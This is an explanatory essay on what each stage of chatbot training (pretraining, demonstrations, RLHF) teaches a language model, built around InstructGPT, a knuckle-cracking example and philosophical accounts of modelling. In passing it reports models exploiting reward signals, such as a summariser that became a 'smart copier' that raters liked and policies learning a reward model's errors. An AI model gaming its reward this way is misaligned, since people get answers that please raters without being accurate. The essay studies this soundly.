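# What pretraining, demonstrations and human preference comparisons each teach a language model

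## How a chatbot is trained: text prediction, demonstrations and comparisons

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers usually train it in three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

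All three stages use data from people, but the data differ in kind. People who write web pages mostly write for one another. People who write the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, known as demonstrations, are showing a machine how to reply to a stranger. Raters compare answers and need not write any themselves. It is therefore not obvious what the finished system is a model of. People often make the strong claim that a system trained with RLHF has learned human preferences. Whether it has depends on what each stage fits, and explaining that requires a few terms.

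### Tokens, losses and policies

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLM Introduction* (2026), a set of lecture slides from Argonne National Laboratory, gives an example in which the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and a model assigns the next token a probability of 0.41 for "mat", 0.19 for "floor" and 0.11 for "sofa". The other tokens in the model's vocabulary share the remaining 0.29. A list of probabilities like this, adding up to one, is called a probability distribution. To write, the model draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the longer text.

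A distribution over next tokens also fixes a distribution over whole answers, because the probabilities multiply. Let x be the prompt and y an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". If the model gives 0.41 to "mat" and then, let us say, 0.5 to a full stop, the ending "mat." has probability 0.205. It therefore makes sense to ask how often a model would give one answer to a question and how often another, even though the network itself only ever handles one token at a time.

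Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. In text prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If the text went on with "mat", the loss at that point is −ln 0.41, or about 0.89; if it went on with "sofa", the loss is about 2.21. Training changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps that lower the average loss. The loss depends only on which token came next, not on whether the text is true.

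The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer, so a language model is a policy even if no one has trained it with rewards. One can read its probabilities as a forecast of how a text will continue or as a rule for choosing what to say, and much of the disagreement about what chatbots model starts with these two readings.

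### One question and three answers

The question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" will serve as an example through the stages of training. It is one of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote for *TruthfulQA*, all of which some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When they asked the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, it replied that you may develop arthritis.

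As far as anyone can tell, it is a myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011) studied 215 people aged 50 to 89 and found no sign that the habit is a risk factor, however long or often they had done it. *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), a review of the evidence, reached the same conclusion, though it mentions case reports of soft-tissue injury from attempts to pop a joint.

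Suppose there are only three answers. The wordings and percentages below are invented, and each row stands for every way of saying roughly the same thing.

| Answer | Wording | Share in web text | Share in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the myth) | "You may get arthritis." | 60% | 10% |
| B (correct, curt) | "Nothing much. It isn't linked to arthritis." | 30% | 60% |
| C (correct, fuller, friendlier) | "Probably nothing to worry about! Studies haven't found more arthritis in people who do it. If a joint hurts, though, have it looked at." | 10% | 30% |

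### The three stages in InstructGPT

The usual historical example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its design in unusual detail.

**Pretraining.** GPT-3 had already been pretrained on a broad sample of internet text. A network that has had only this training is called a base model. If it fitted the invented web text exactly, it would give answer A 60 per cent of the time. It might also fail to answer, since a question on a web page is not always followed by an answer. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a base GPT-3 that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", which is a valid continuation because the line could come from an exam paper.

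**Supervised fine-tuning.** After a screening test, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations. The training set covered 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and the rest came from customers trying out earlier models. Where a contractor had also written the prompt, half of the demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter. This stage uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log probability of the next token, but on different text. In the knuckle example, the network now trains on answers of which 60 per cent are B and 10 per cent are still A, because contractors can believe the myth too.

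**RLHF** has two parts. For each of 33,207 training prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers that the models had produced. A ranking of four answers contains six preference comparisons, each a record that the rater put one answer above another, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Its training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of one answer being chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. When a rater picks answer C over answer B, the record does not include the reason, so C may have won because it was friendlier, fuller or, in the rater's view, more reliable.

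The reinforcement learning itself used another 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no human answers or rankings. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a prompt and lets the current policy, which starts out as a copy of the SFT model, write an answer.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
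4. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a high net score become more probable, and the cycle begins again.

During this training, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in training on pretraining text, because without it the models' scores fell on several public language tests.

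This report divides training into three stages, which are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also describe three steps, but theirs are supervised fine-tuning, training the reward model, and reinforcement learning. They leave out pretraining because they started from a model that was already pretrained, and they count separately the two steps that this report groups together as RLHF.

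Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-3 together took less than two per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. This difference raises the question of how much of the base model remains after the later training.

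### What the raters preferred, and who they were

The effect on contractors' ratings was nonetheless large. On prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, they preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's output 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

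Because InstructGPT was trained to please 40 people, Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original team. That is decent evidence that the result does not depend on the original team's quirks, although the new raters came from the same two suppliers.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size, but this result is much weaker evidence about anything other than preference. On the TruthfulQA questions, most of the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3 did, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. So raters can prefer a model overall even if it isn't more accurate. The instructions to raters also changed. Contractors producing the training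 data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while in the final evaluations they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned from judgements made under a different standard from the one used in the published comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues are more modest about whose preferences the model learns than much later writing about RLHF. They say the procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", chiefly the hired raters and the researchers themselves, and they distinguish this from any broader notion of human values. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and most comparisons went to only one rater to save money. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled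 edge cases in a shared chat room, so the data reflect their preferences too. Customers also influenced the data, since their prompts determined which questions came up. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees.

### Where the method came from

RLHF was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on tasks that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, while one network fitted a reward function to their choices and another trained on that reward. The backflip took about an hour of human time. Ziegler,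 Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. When trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, it became what they call a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the article. Raters liked the results very much, perhaps because some of them checked for copying as a quick way of checking for accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to reduce this kind of mismatch between what raters chose and what researchers wanted by giving raters detailed instructions and regular feedback on their judgements. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the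 summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. InstructGPT was later trained with the same procedure on whatever requests customers submitted.

Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, now uses other signals in addition to human comparisons. These include distillation, in which one model learns from several specialised ones, and rewards from automatic checks. According to Lambert, leading systems such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of post-training.

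## What it means for a trained system to be a model of something

Engineers call GPT-3 a language model and the network that scores its answers a reward model, but neither name specifies what the system is a model of. The phrase "model of" has at least three senses, and a system can be a model of something different in each. In the statistical sense, a trained system is a model of the distribution that minimizes its training loss. In the scientific sense, it is a model of whatever someone uses it to represent for some purpose. In the functional sense, a state inside a system represents whatever selection or training shaped that state to track, so the state can be wrong.

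A thermometer can closely match the instrument used to calibrate it and still give the wrong temperature. Suppose a workshop makes a thermometer by marking a scale on a glass tube. It puts the tube beside a reference instrument at many temperatures and places the marks to minimize the average squared difference between the two readings. The reference instrument reads two degrees too high, so in a room at 20 °C both it and the new thermometer show 22 °C.

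In the statistical sense, the thermometer is a perfect model of the reference instrument's readings. Moving the marks to show the true temperature would raise the squared loss from zero to four. In the scientific sense, the target depends on the user. A householder may use the thermometer to represent the room's temperature, and an error of two degrees hardly matters for deciding whether to light a fire, though it would matter to a chemist. A climber can use the same thermometer to estimate altitude by putting it in boiling water, since water boils at a lower temperature higher up. In the functional sense, the height of the liquid represents temperature because the workshop made it to track temperature, so the reading of 22 is an error even if nobody looks at it.

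One could object that the workshop selected only for agreement with the reference instrument, which would make 22 correct. We can't settle this from the calibration procedure alone; we also need to know what the workshop was trying to make. The same difficulty arises for a reward model, which developers fit to raters' recorded choices in the hope of measuring how good an answer is.

### The distribution with the lowest loss

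In the knuckle example, if each answer counts as a single outcome, a network that matches the web text exactly has an average loss of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. A network that matches the demonstrations instead (10, 60 and 30 percent) would have a loss of about 1.66 on the same web text. It repeats the myth far less often, but its loss is higher because most answers in the web text repeat the myth.

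*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses the statistical sense when it describes these systems as models of the distribution of token sequences that a huge population of people has produced. In the same sense, a reward model models a distribution over choices, such as how often raters pick C over B. Reinforcement learning has no recorded answers to match. Its objective still has an optimal distribution of answers, but that distribution depends on the reward model's scores and the KL penalty, and perhaps nobody has ever written or chosen answers in those proportions.

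A network's parameters, data and training time are all limited, so it may also fail to learn the distribution with the lowest loss. That distribution is a standard for judging the network and may not describe it very well.

### Scientific models and their users

Philosophers of science often begin with what people use a model for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses the term "target system" for the part of the world that a model represents. In the billiard-ball model of a gas, a standard example, the target system is the gas. Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, argues that a model consists of a structure and an interpretation, which he calls a construal. The structure alone does not fix the target, since the same exponential curve can represent a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction.

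A construal has four parts:

- The assignment links parts of the model to parts of the target.
- The intended scope is the set of features that the modeller wants the model to represent.
- Dynamical fidelity criteria set how close the model's output must come to what really happens.
- Representational fidelity criteria set how closely the model's internal structure must match the causes at work in the target.

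Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, illustrates scope with Vito Volterra's account of fish in the Adriatic after the First World War. Volterra wrote two equations for the sizes of a predator population and a prey population, and used them to explain why a wartime lull in fishing had favoured the sharks. The equations contain nothing about climate or where the fish live. If the model's scope included these things, it would imply that neither makes any difference, so the model needs a narrow scope.

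Anyone who calls a reward model a model of human preferences therefore needs to specify a construal, because the claim alone doesn't supply one. The assignment might link a higher score to a stronger preference. The scope might be adults in general, or only the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT. A dynamical criterion might require the scores to predict 70 per cent of new choices, and a representational criterion might require high scores to arise from the same features that lead people to prefer an answer.

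Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, considers the objection that a construal cannot guide the making of a large language model, because training adjusts the parameters automatically and nobody knows in advance what each will stand for. Grindrod replies that researchers can study the links between network and target afterwards. Developers also have indirect control, because they test each model on tasks such as detecting paraphrases and use the results when they build the next one. Weisberg's account suggests a shorter reply, that scientists can discover models as well as construct them. Biologists, for example, use the fruit fly, which nobody built, as a model of other organisms. A network can therefore become a scientific model after training, if someone supplies a construal and finds evidence for it.

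How much a model has to get right is a separate question. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt list eight theses about scientific models that they consider widely agreed. They add a ninth of their own, about possibility and necessity, which comes last in this table.

| Thesis | Example from astronomy |
|---|---|
| Representing a real system accurately generally takes a model as well as a theory. | Newton's laws give an orbit for Mercury only once someone adds masses, positions and momenta. |
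| Models usually approximate and idealise. | The Sun and Mercury become points. |
| A model can represent a phenomenon with or without its causes or mechanism. | The Newtonian model includes the force of gravity but not how gravity crosses space. |
| A model need not correspond exactly to its target. | Mercury's real orbit differs slightly from the Newtonian one. |
| One system can have several models. | Some models of Mercury's orbit put the Earth at the centre. |
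| A model leaves things out, and other models may cover them. | Mercury's magnetic field needs an electromagnetic model. |
| Different models suit different scientific purposes. | The Newtonian model is no help in understanding how Mercury interacts with the solar wind. |
| A model can have "surplus structure", parts that represent nothing. | The Newtonian model has the Sun at rest, but nobody has to believe in absolute space. |
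| A model can represent "modal structure", meaning what could or must happen. | In Kepler's model, Venus must show phases like the Moon's because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. |

These theses are fairly easy to satisfy. Ladyman and Nefdt hold that a model is successful if it makes precise, successful predictions, and they point out that the best geocentric models predicted planetary motions to several significant figures. They also cite the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, in which thermometers became reliable before anyone could say with confidence what they measured. By this standard, a reward model could be a good scientific model of raters' choices without reproducing anything about how people choose.

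To capture modal structure, a reward model must also be right about what raters would choose if the answers were quite different. A model that predicts choices among the answers InstructGPT tends to give might still be wrong about that. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that successful prediction does not guarantee an accurate picture of modal structure, though realists about science treat persistent success as a sign of it. The two use the theses to argue that language models are models of some aspects of language, a claim about pretraining more than about preferences.

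### Internal states that can be wrong

The functional sense applies to parts of a system and does not need a user. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions that many theories of representation have converged on. The internal state must reliably carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense.

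These conditions don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution appeals to the state's function. If evolution selected the state for its role in dealing with flies, the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. In a neural network, training can do the selecting, and for some artificial systems the designers' intentions might also assign a function.

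Researchers can test for representations of this kind. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the verb should be "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If it succeeds, the information is present. They then remove that information and see whether the network starts choosing the wrong verb. If the network writes "is" without this intervention, they can check whether the probe also classifies the subject as singular and whether changing the internal state to plural corrects the verb. If both are true, that is evidence that the original state misrepresented the subject. But Millière and Buckner point out that such experiments cannot by themselves show that a state has a standard of correctness, which also requires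 a theory of what the state is for.

### Direction of fit

Even if the target is clear, we can ask whether the model or the target is at fault when they disagree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, compared a shopper's list with the list that a detective makes while following the shopper. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective corrects a mismatch between list and basket by changing the list, while the shopper corrects it by changing the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. According to Frost (2012), they usually understand Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance in these terms.

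In pretraining, the network plays the same role as the detective's list. If a web page repeats the knuckle myth and the network gave the myth a low probability, the mismatch is the network's error, and training changes the network rather than the page.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so training again changes the network and not the text. But contractors write demonstrations to show what a good answer looks like, so a demonstration also sets a standard for the model's answers. If the finished model gives a worse answer, it has answered badly as well as failed to predict what a contractor would write. The demonstration can also be wrong. A contractor who writes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis has made a mistake about what the model should say, whereas a web page with the same claim is still good evidence of what web pages contain.

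The reward model's role changes partway through RLHF. While it is learning from comparisons, its scores are supposed to match the raters' choices, just as the detective's notes are supposed to match what the shopper buys. If the raters chose C and the reward model scored B higher, the scores are wrong. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the scores become the standard, and a low score counts against the answer. This is like giving the detective's notes to a second shopper as a shopping list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the first shopper had bought margarine, the second shopper will follow the list correctly by buying butter.

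Direction of fit concerns what counts as a mistake, which can differ even though training changes the network's parameters in every case. In pretraining, the network's probabilities have to match existing text, while in reinforcement learning its own answers have to score highly.

### From training to the trained network

People arguing about what a system models often confuse the objective, the data and the trained network. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the loss on the next token. The data are the texts or comparisons used in training. The trained network is the result, including its parameters and internal states. In the thermometer example, the objective is the squared difference, the data are the reference readings, and the marked tube corresponds to the trained network.

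Two networks trained on the same objective can still differ because their data differ. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares one system that answers questions about baseball with another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why only one is good at describing how to whisk an egg.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that, because developers pretrain language models to minimise next-token prediction error, the models only predict tokens and therefore cannot have sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. They object that this argument leaves out fine-tuning, which optimises the network for further functions, and that the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does.

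Grzankowski and colleagues support the point about fine-tuning with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy, because the manufacturer added colours and moulds after children took to playing with it. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues class it as a water displacer that happens to lubricate. They think a chatbot is more like Play-Doh, because developers have optimised it for answering questions.

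This analogy doesn't help with a base model, where the argument has to rest on the difference between a system's training objective and a full description of the system. The grammar experiments support that argument. The next-token objective contains nothing about singular and plural, yet Millière and Buckner cite work in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity made its verb agreement worse.

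*Talking About Large Language Models* calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about what these systems do, but adds that it is enough to solve some reasoning problems that were not in the training data, though unreliably. The paper is therefore not a clear example of the fallacy, although Grzankowski and colleagues quote a later version of it as a statement of the view they oppose. Rejecting the fallacy does not show that a model can reason. As Millière and Buckner say, that takes experiments on the trained network.

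Conversely, training a system on people's preferences does not guarantee that it represents them. If raters choose the longer of two answers 70 per cent of the time, a reward model that scores answers only by their token count will agree with the raters on 70 per cent of comparisons. That is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, about 73 per cent. Yet the model would contain no state that tracks whether anyone found an answer useful, true or kind.

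The policy is one step further from the raters. It could produce high-scoring answers without representing anyone's preferences, much as a shopper can fill a basket from a list without knowing who will eat the food. Some reward models and policies may well contain states that track what people want, but to establish this, researchers would have to find those states, show that the network uses them, and explain why tracking preferences is their function.

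## Pretraining: a model of text, of language or of its authors

During pretraining, a network learns to give high probability to each next token in existing texts. If it did this perfectly, it would match the frequencies in its training text, including the frequency of mistakes. This follows from a few lines of algebra and is undisputed, but people disagree about what else a network models as it gets close to those frequencies. It might model the English language, the minds of English speakers, or the people who wrote the text.

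### Why the lowest loss matches the text

Let p be the distribution of answers in the text and q the network's distribution. Whenever answer y comes up, the loss is −ln q(y), and y comes up in a share p(y) of cases. The average loss, or cross-entropy, is therefore

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

where Σ stands for a sum over all the answers. Adding Σ p(y) ln p(y) and taking it away again splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

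H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second part is the KL divergence from the data to the model. It can't be negative, because ln t is never more than t − 1 and equals it only when t = 1. Putting q(y)/p(y) in place of t gives

−KL = Σ p(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 1 − 1 = 0

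with equality only if q(y) = p(y) for every answer. So the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are exactly the shares in the text.

The prediction loss penalises a model for being more accurate than its sources. In the knuckle example, the web text splits 60/30/10 between the myth (A), the curt correct answer (B) and the fuller correct answer (C). The earlier loss of 0.90 for matching this text is its entropy in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is the lowest loss any network can achieve. The loss of 1.66 for the more truthful proportions 10/60/30 is that entropy plus a KL divergence of about 0.76. A model that gave the myth only 1 per cent probability, and split the rest two to one between B and C, would have a loss of about 3.00. If it gave the myth zero probability, its loss would be infinite.

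Training would undo the extra accuracy. A network computes a raw score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The slope of the average loss with respect to an answer's score is then q(y) − p(y). For the network at 10/60/30, the slopes are −0.5 for A, +0.3 for B and +0.2 for C. Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score of A, the myth, and lowers the other two until the probabilities reach 60/30/10.

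Real networks predict tokens rather than whole answers, but the same algebra applies because the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. More importantly, p depends on the preceding text. The shares after the knuckle question may differ between a doctors' website and a forum. Most long passages also occur only once in the training text, so the network can't copy a frequency and has to estimate one from passages that are similar in some way. Much of the disagreement about what the network models is about what it has to learn in order to estimate well.

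### Frequent, true and preferred

A large majority for the myth about knuckles would be good evidence that it was true if everyone who wrote about it had checked independently and each was more likely to be right than wrong. But people copy from one another. When a thousand sites repost an article, it counts a thousand times in the text, though the copies add no evidence. People who know that the habit is harmless also have little reason to write about it.

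Frequency is no better as a guide to what people prefer. Answer C makes up 10 per cent of the web text, perhaps only because it takes longer to write, but most readers might still like it best. People also write many advertisements and insults that few would choose to receive.

For some features of language, though, frequency does settle what is correct. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that an error becomes the norm once enough people make it. The classical Latin for eighteen was *duodeviginti*, "two from twenty". More regular forms replaced it, and the Italian *diciotto*, "ten and eight", is now correct because that is what Italians say. But knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis, however many people write that it does. A network that matches the frequencies in its training text can therefore learn the correct Italian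 numerals and still be wrong about whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

But developers filter web text for "high-quality" material before training on it, as Veres (2022) describes in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a large web crawl partly by comparing its pages with text from books, and the filtered version gave better results on language tasks. Other developers trained a model on Wikipedia and judged web pages by how well that model could predict them. The paper on the Pile, a well-known training set, describes text as "high-quality" or similar 33 times without defining the term. As far as Veres can tell, it mostly means complete sentences that an editor has checked. Veres objects that when researchers claim to study language as people actually use it, discarding the untidy part brings back a standard of correct grammar that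 they had rejected.

Such choices can also change what a network learns about knuckles. Suppose 80 per cent of the web text on the subject comes from forum posts, which split 70/25/5 between the three answers, and 20 per cent comes from health reference sites, which split 20/50/30. Together they give the original 60/30/10. If the developers count each reference page four times, the two sources have equal weight and the shares become 45/37.5/17.5. The lowest-loss network now repeats the myth less often, although nobody has written anything new or checked any facts about joints. So pretraining already contains a preference, but it is the developers' preference for the kind of document they trust or like more, and nobody has compared two answers to the same question.

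### The corpus and the language behind it

Veres concludes that we should call language models "corpus models", a corpus being a body of text. A network learns only from its corpus, and changing the corpus changes what the network can do. Veres adds that the name would make bias easier to understand, because we would expect a corpus model trained on biased text to be biased, whereas bias in a "language model" seems puzzling because a language isn't biased.

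This is plainly right about the training loss, but it has a difficulty as an account of the target, because networks are also useful for text outside the corpus. Suppose nobody in the corpus has ever asked what happens if you crack your toes while waiting for a bus. The network still gives probabilities to the possible answers, and it makes sense to ask whether those probabilities are good. If the corpus were the whole target, they could not be right or wrong.

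Grindrod makes a similar point from the way developers work. A network that reproduced its corpus perfectly would be overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental details that don't carry over to new text. Developers try to prevent this. GPT-3, for example, was trained with weight decay, which discourages very large parameters. Developers also judge the network on tasks whose data they try to keep out of the corpus. Grindrod also replies that fine-tuning takes a model beyond its corpus, which is true of chatbots but doesn't apply to a base model.

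Ladyman and Nefdt treat the corpus as a sample. Cosmologists fit statistical models to huge collections of telescope data, and the results are models of the universe as well as of the data. In the same way, a network that predicts text from outside its corpus is to some extent a model of everything people write. But the filtered web is far from a random sample, so a network will be a better model of the kinds of writing that developers include.

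the filtered web is far from a random sample, so a network will be a better model of the kinds of writing that developers let in.

Borchmann avoids the gap between corpus and language by following Mańczak, who defines language as everything people say and write. On this view, rules of grammar are just very frequent patterns, and exceptions are rare ones. Borchmann and Veres therefore disagree mostly about the word "language", since both think these networks model text.

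Borchmann also argues for the definition. Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make water from them. Mańczak thought that linguists should test their analyses in the same way, by producing sentences from the parts they claim to have found. Language models produce fluent text from patterns of frequency, and Borchmann takes this as large-scale support for Mańczak.

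Computer code shows why the inference is risky. The designers of a programming language write down its grammar, so we know it has one. Yet Veres reports that syntax errors spoiled only about 3 per cent of the answers that GPT-Neo, an early model trained partly on code, gave to introductory programming problems. If producing good sentences from frequencies showed that English is fundamentally a matter of frequency, producing good code would show the same about Python, and we know that Python is not. The totality is also an impractical target, because most speech goes unrecorded and no corpus comes near to including it.

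Grindrod proposes that a language model is a model of a public language, meaning the conventions a community shares, rather than of the text or anything in a speaker's head. Conventions belong to groups, not individuals, and a community has a convention only if its members' usage reflects it. A record of usage across a very large group, which is what networks train on, is therefore a good place to look for conventions.

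Chomsky has long objected that public languages are poor objects of scientific study because the boundaries between them are political. Some German dialects, for example, are closer to Dutch than to other German dialects. Grindrod answers that economists can study wages in the north of England even though someone has to decide where the north starts.

The knuckle example raises a different problem, because both the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and its denial are good English. The 60/30 split between A and B therefore cannot be a fact about English. Grindrod accepts that networks learn much besides conventions and claims only that conventions are among the things they track. Anyone who uses a network as a model of English would have to treat its answers about arthritis as outside the model's scope.

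Ladyman and Nefdt think networks capture some of the modal structure of language, which includes facts about which sentences are possible. In one experiment they cite, Linzen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time when four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. But the network was trained on exactly that task, so the result shows what a network can learn about agreement rather than what it learns from predicting text. Wilcox and colleagues (2018) tested networks on sentences such as "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?", where "who" stands for the person Vinesh met, so no other person's name can follow "met". The networks gave lower probabilities to words that wrongly filled the gap.

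A harder test is whether networks also reflect the limits on what a human language can be like. Some linguists argue that they don't, because they will learn any pattern. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes experiments for and against this view. Mitchell and Bowers (2020) found that recurrent networks, an older design, could learn verb agreement in languages with reversed or shuffled word order. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 on altered English and found that they predicted ordinary English best and randomly shuffled sentences worst.

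The cross-entropy formula helps in interpreting that last result. Random shuffling makes text less predictable, which raises its entropy, so even a perfect predictor would do worse on it. Shuffling by a fixed rule is a fairer comparison because one can always undo the rule, so the entropy of whole sentences doesn't change. The GPT-2 models still did worse on these sentences than on ordinary English. That is decent evidence that they learn human-like word order more easily, but it doesn't show that they can't learn the shuffled order.

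### What people write and what they know

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and writes. The two can differ. English grammar allows a sentence with a thousand "very"s in a row, but nobody will write one. Conversely, people write sentences like "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", which some theories of English syntax treat as an exception to the grammar.

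The philosopher Gabe Dupre (2021) argues that if the gap between competence and performance is wide, we may learn little about competence from a network trained to imitate performance. Millière stresses that this conclusion depends on a wide gap, which many linguists do not accept. The belief in a wide gap also rests partly on the claim that nobody could learn a language from examples alone, and language models give some reason to doubt that claim.

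A stronger position is that the networks are the wrong kind of system. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call them useless for linguistics, partly because they are probabilistic models that need vast amounts of data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, think this confuses what a system learns from with what it can represent. Children learn to talk from sounds, but that does not mean they can represent only sounds. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical, grouping words into phrases within phrases, and linguists have written grammars of that kind for decades.

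Whether a network learns rules based on sentence structure depends on its training. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, McCoy and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions and found that they relied on word order instead of sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule.

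GPT-3 and GPT-4 trained on roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears, so their success is weak evidence about how children learn language. Millière therefore gives more weight to experiments with smaller corpora, which have had mixed results. Misra and Mahowald (2024) took a corpus of 100 million words and removed every phrase like "a lovely three days", in which "a" oddly goes with a plural. Models trained on the remaining text could still handle such phrases, probably because they had learned from related ones. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained models on 9.6 million words of speech to children, and the models failed to learn the structural rule for English yes/no questions.

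Millière notes that large models such as GPT-4 hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, whereas people often do. This is odd for a model of linguistic performance, because a network with the lowest possible loss would make mistakes as often as its sources. But GPT-4 also went through post-training, so its grammatical accuracy may not come from pretraining.

A base model can also hold information that does not show up in its answers. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports that base models tend to give grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. In preliminary tests, that ability appeared after fine-tuning on a small set of examples, none of them about grammar. The same may be true of facts. A base model that repeats the knuckle myth 60 per cent of the time might hold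 plenty of information that it is a myth, and we could not tell from its answers alone.

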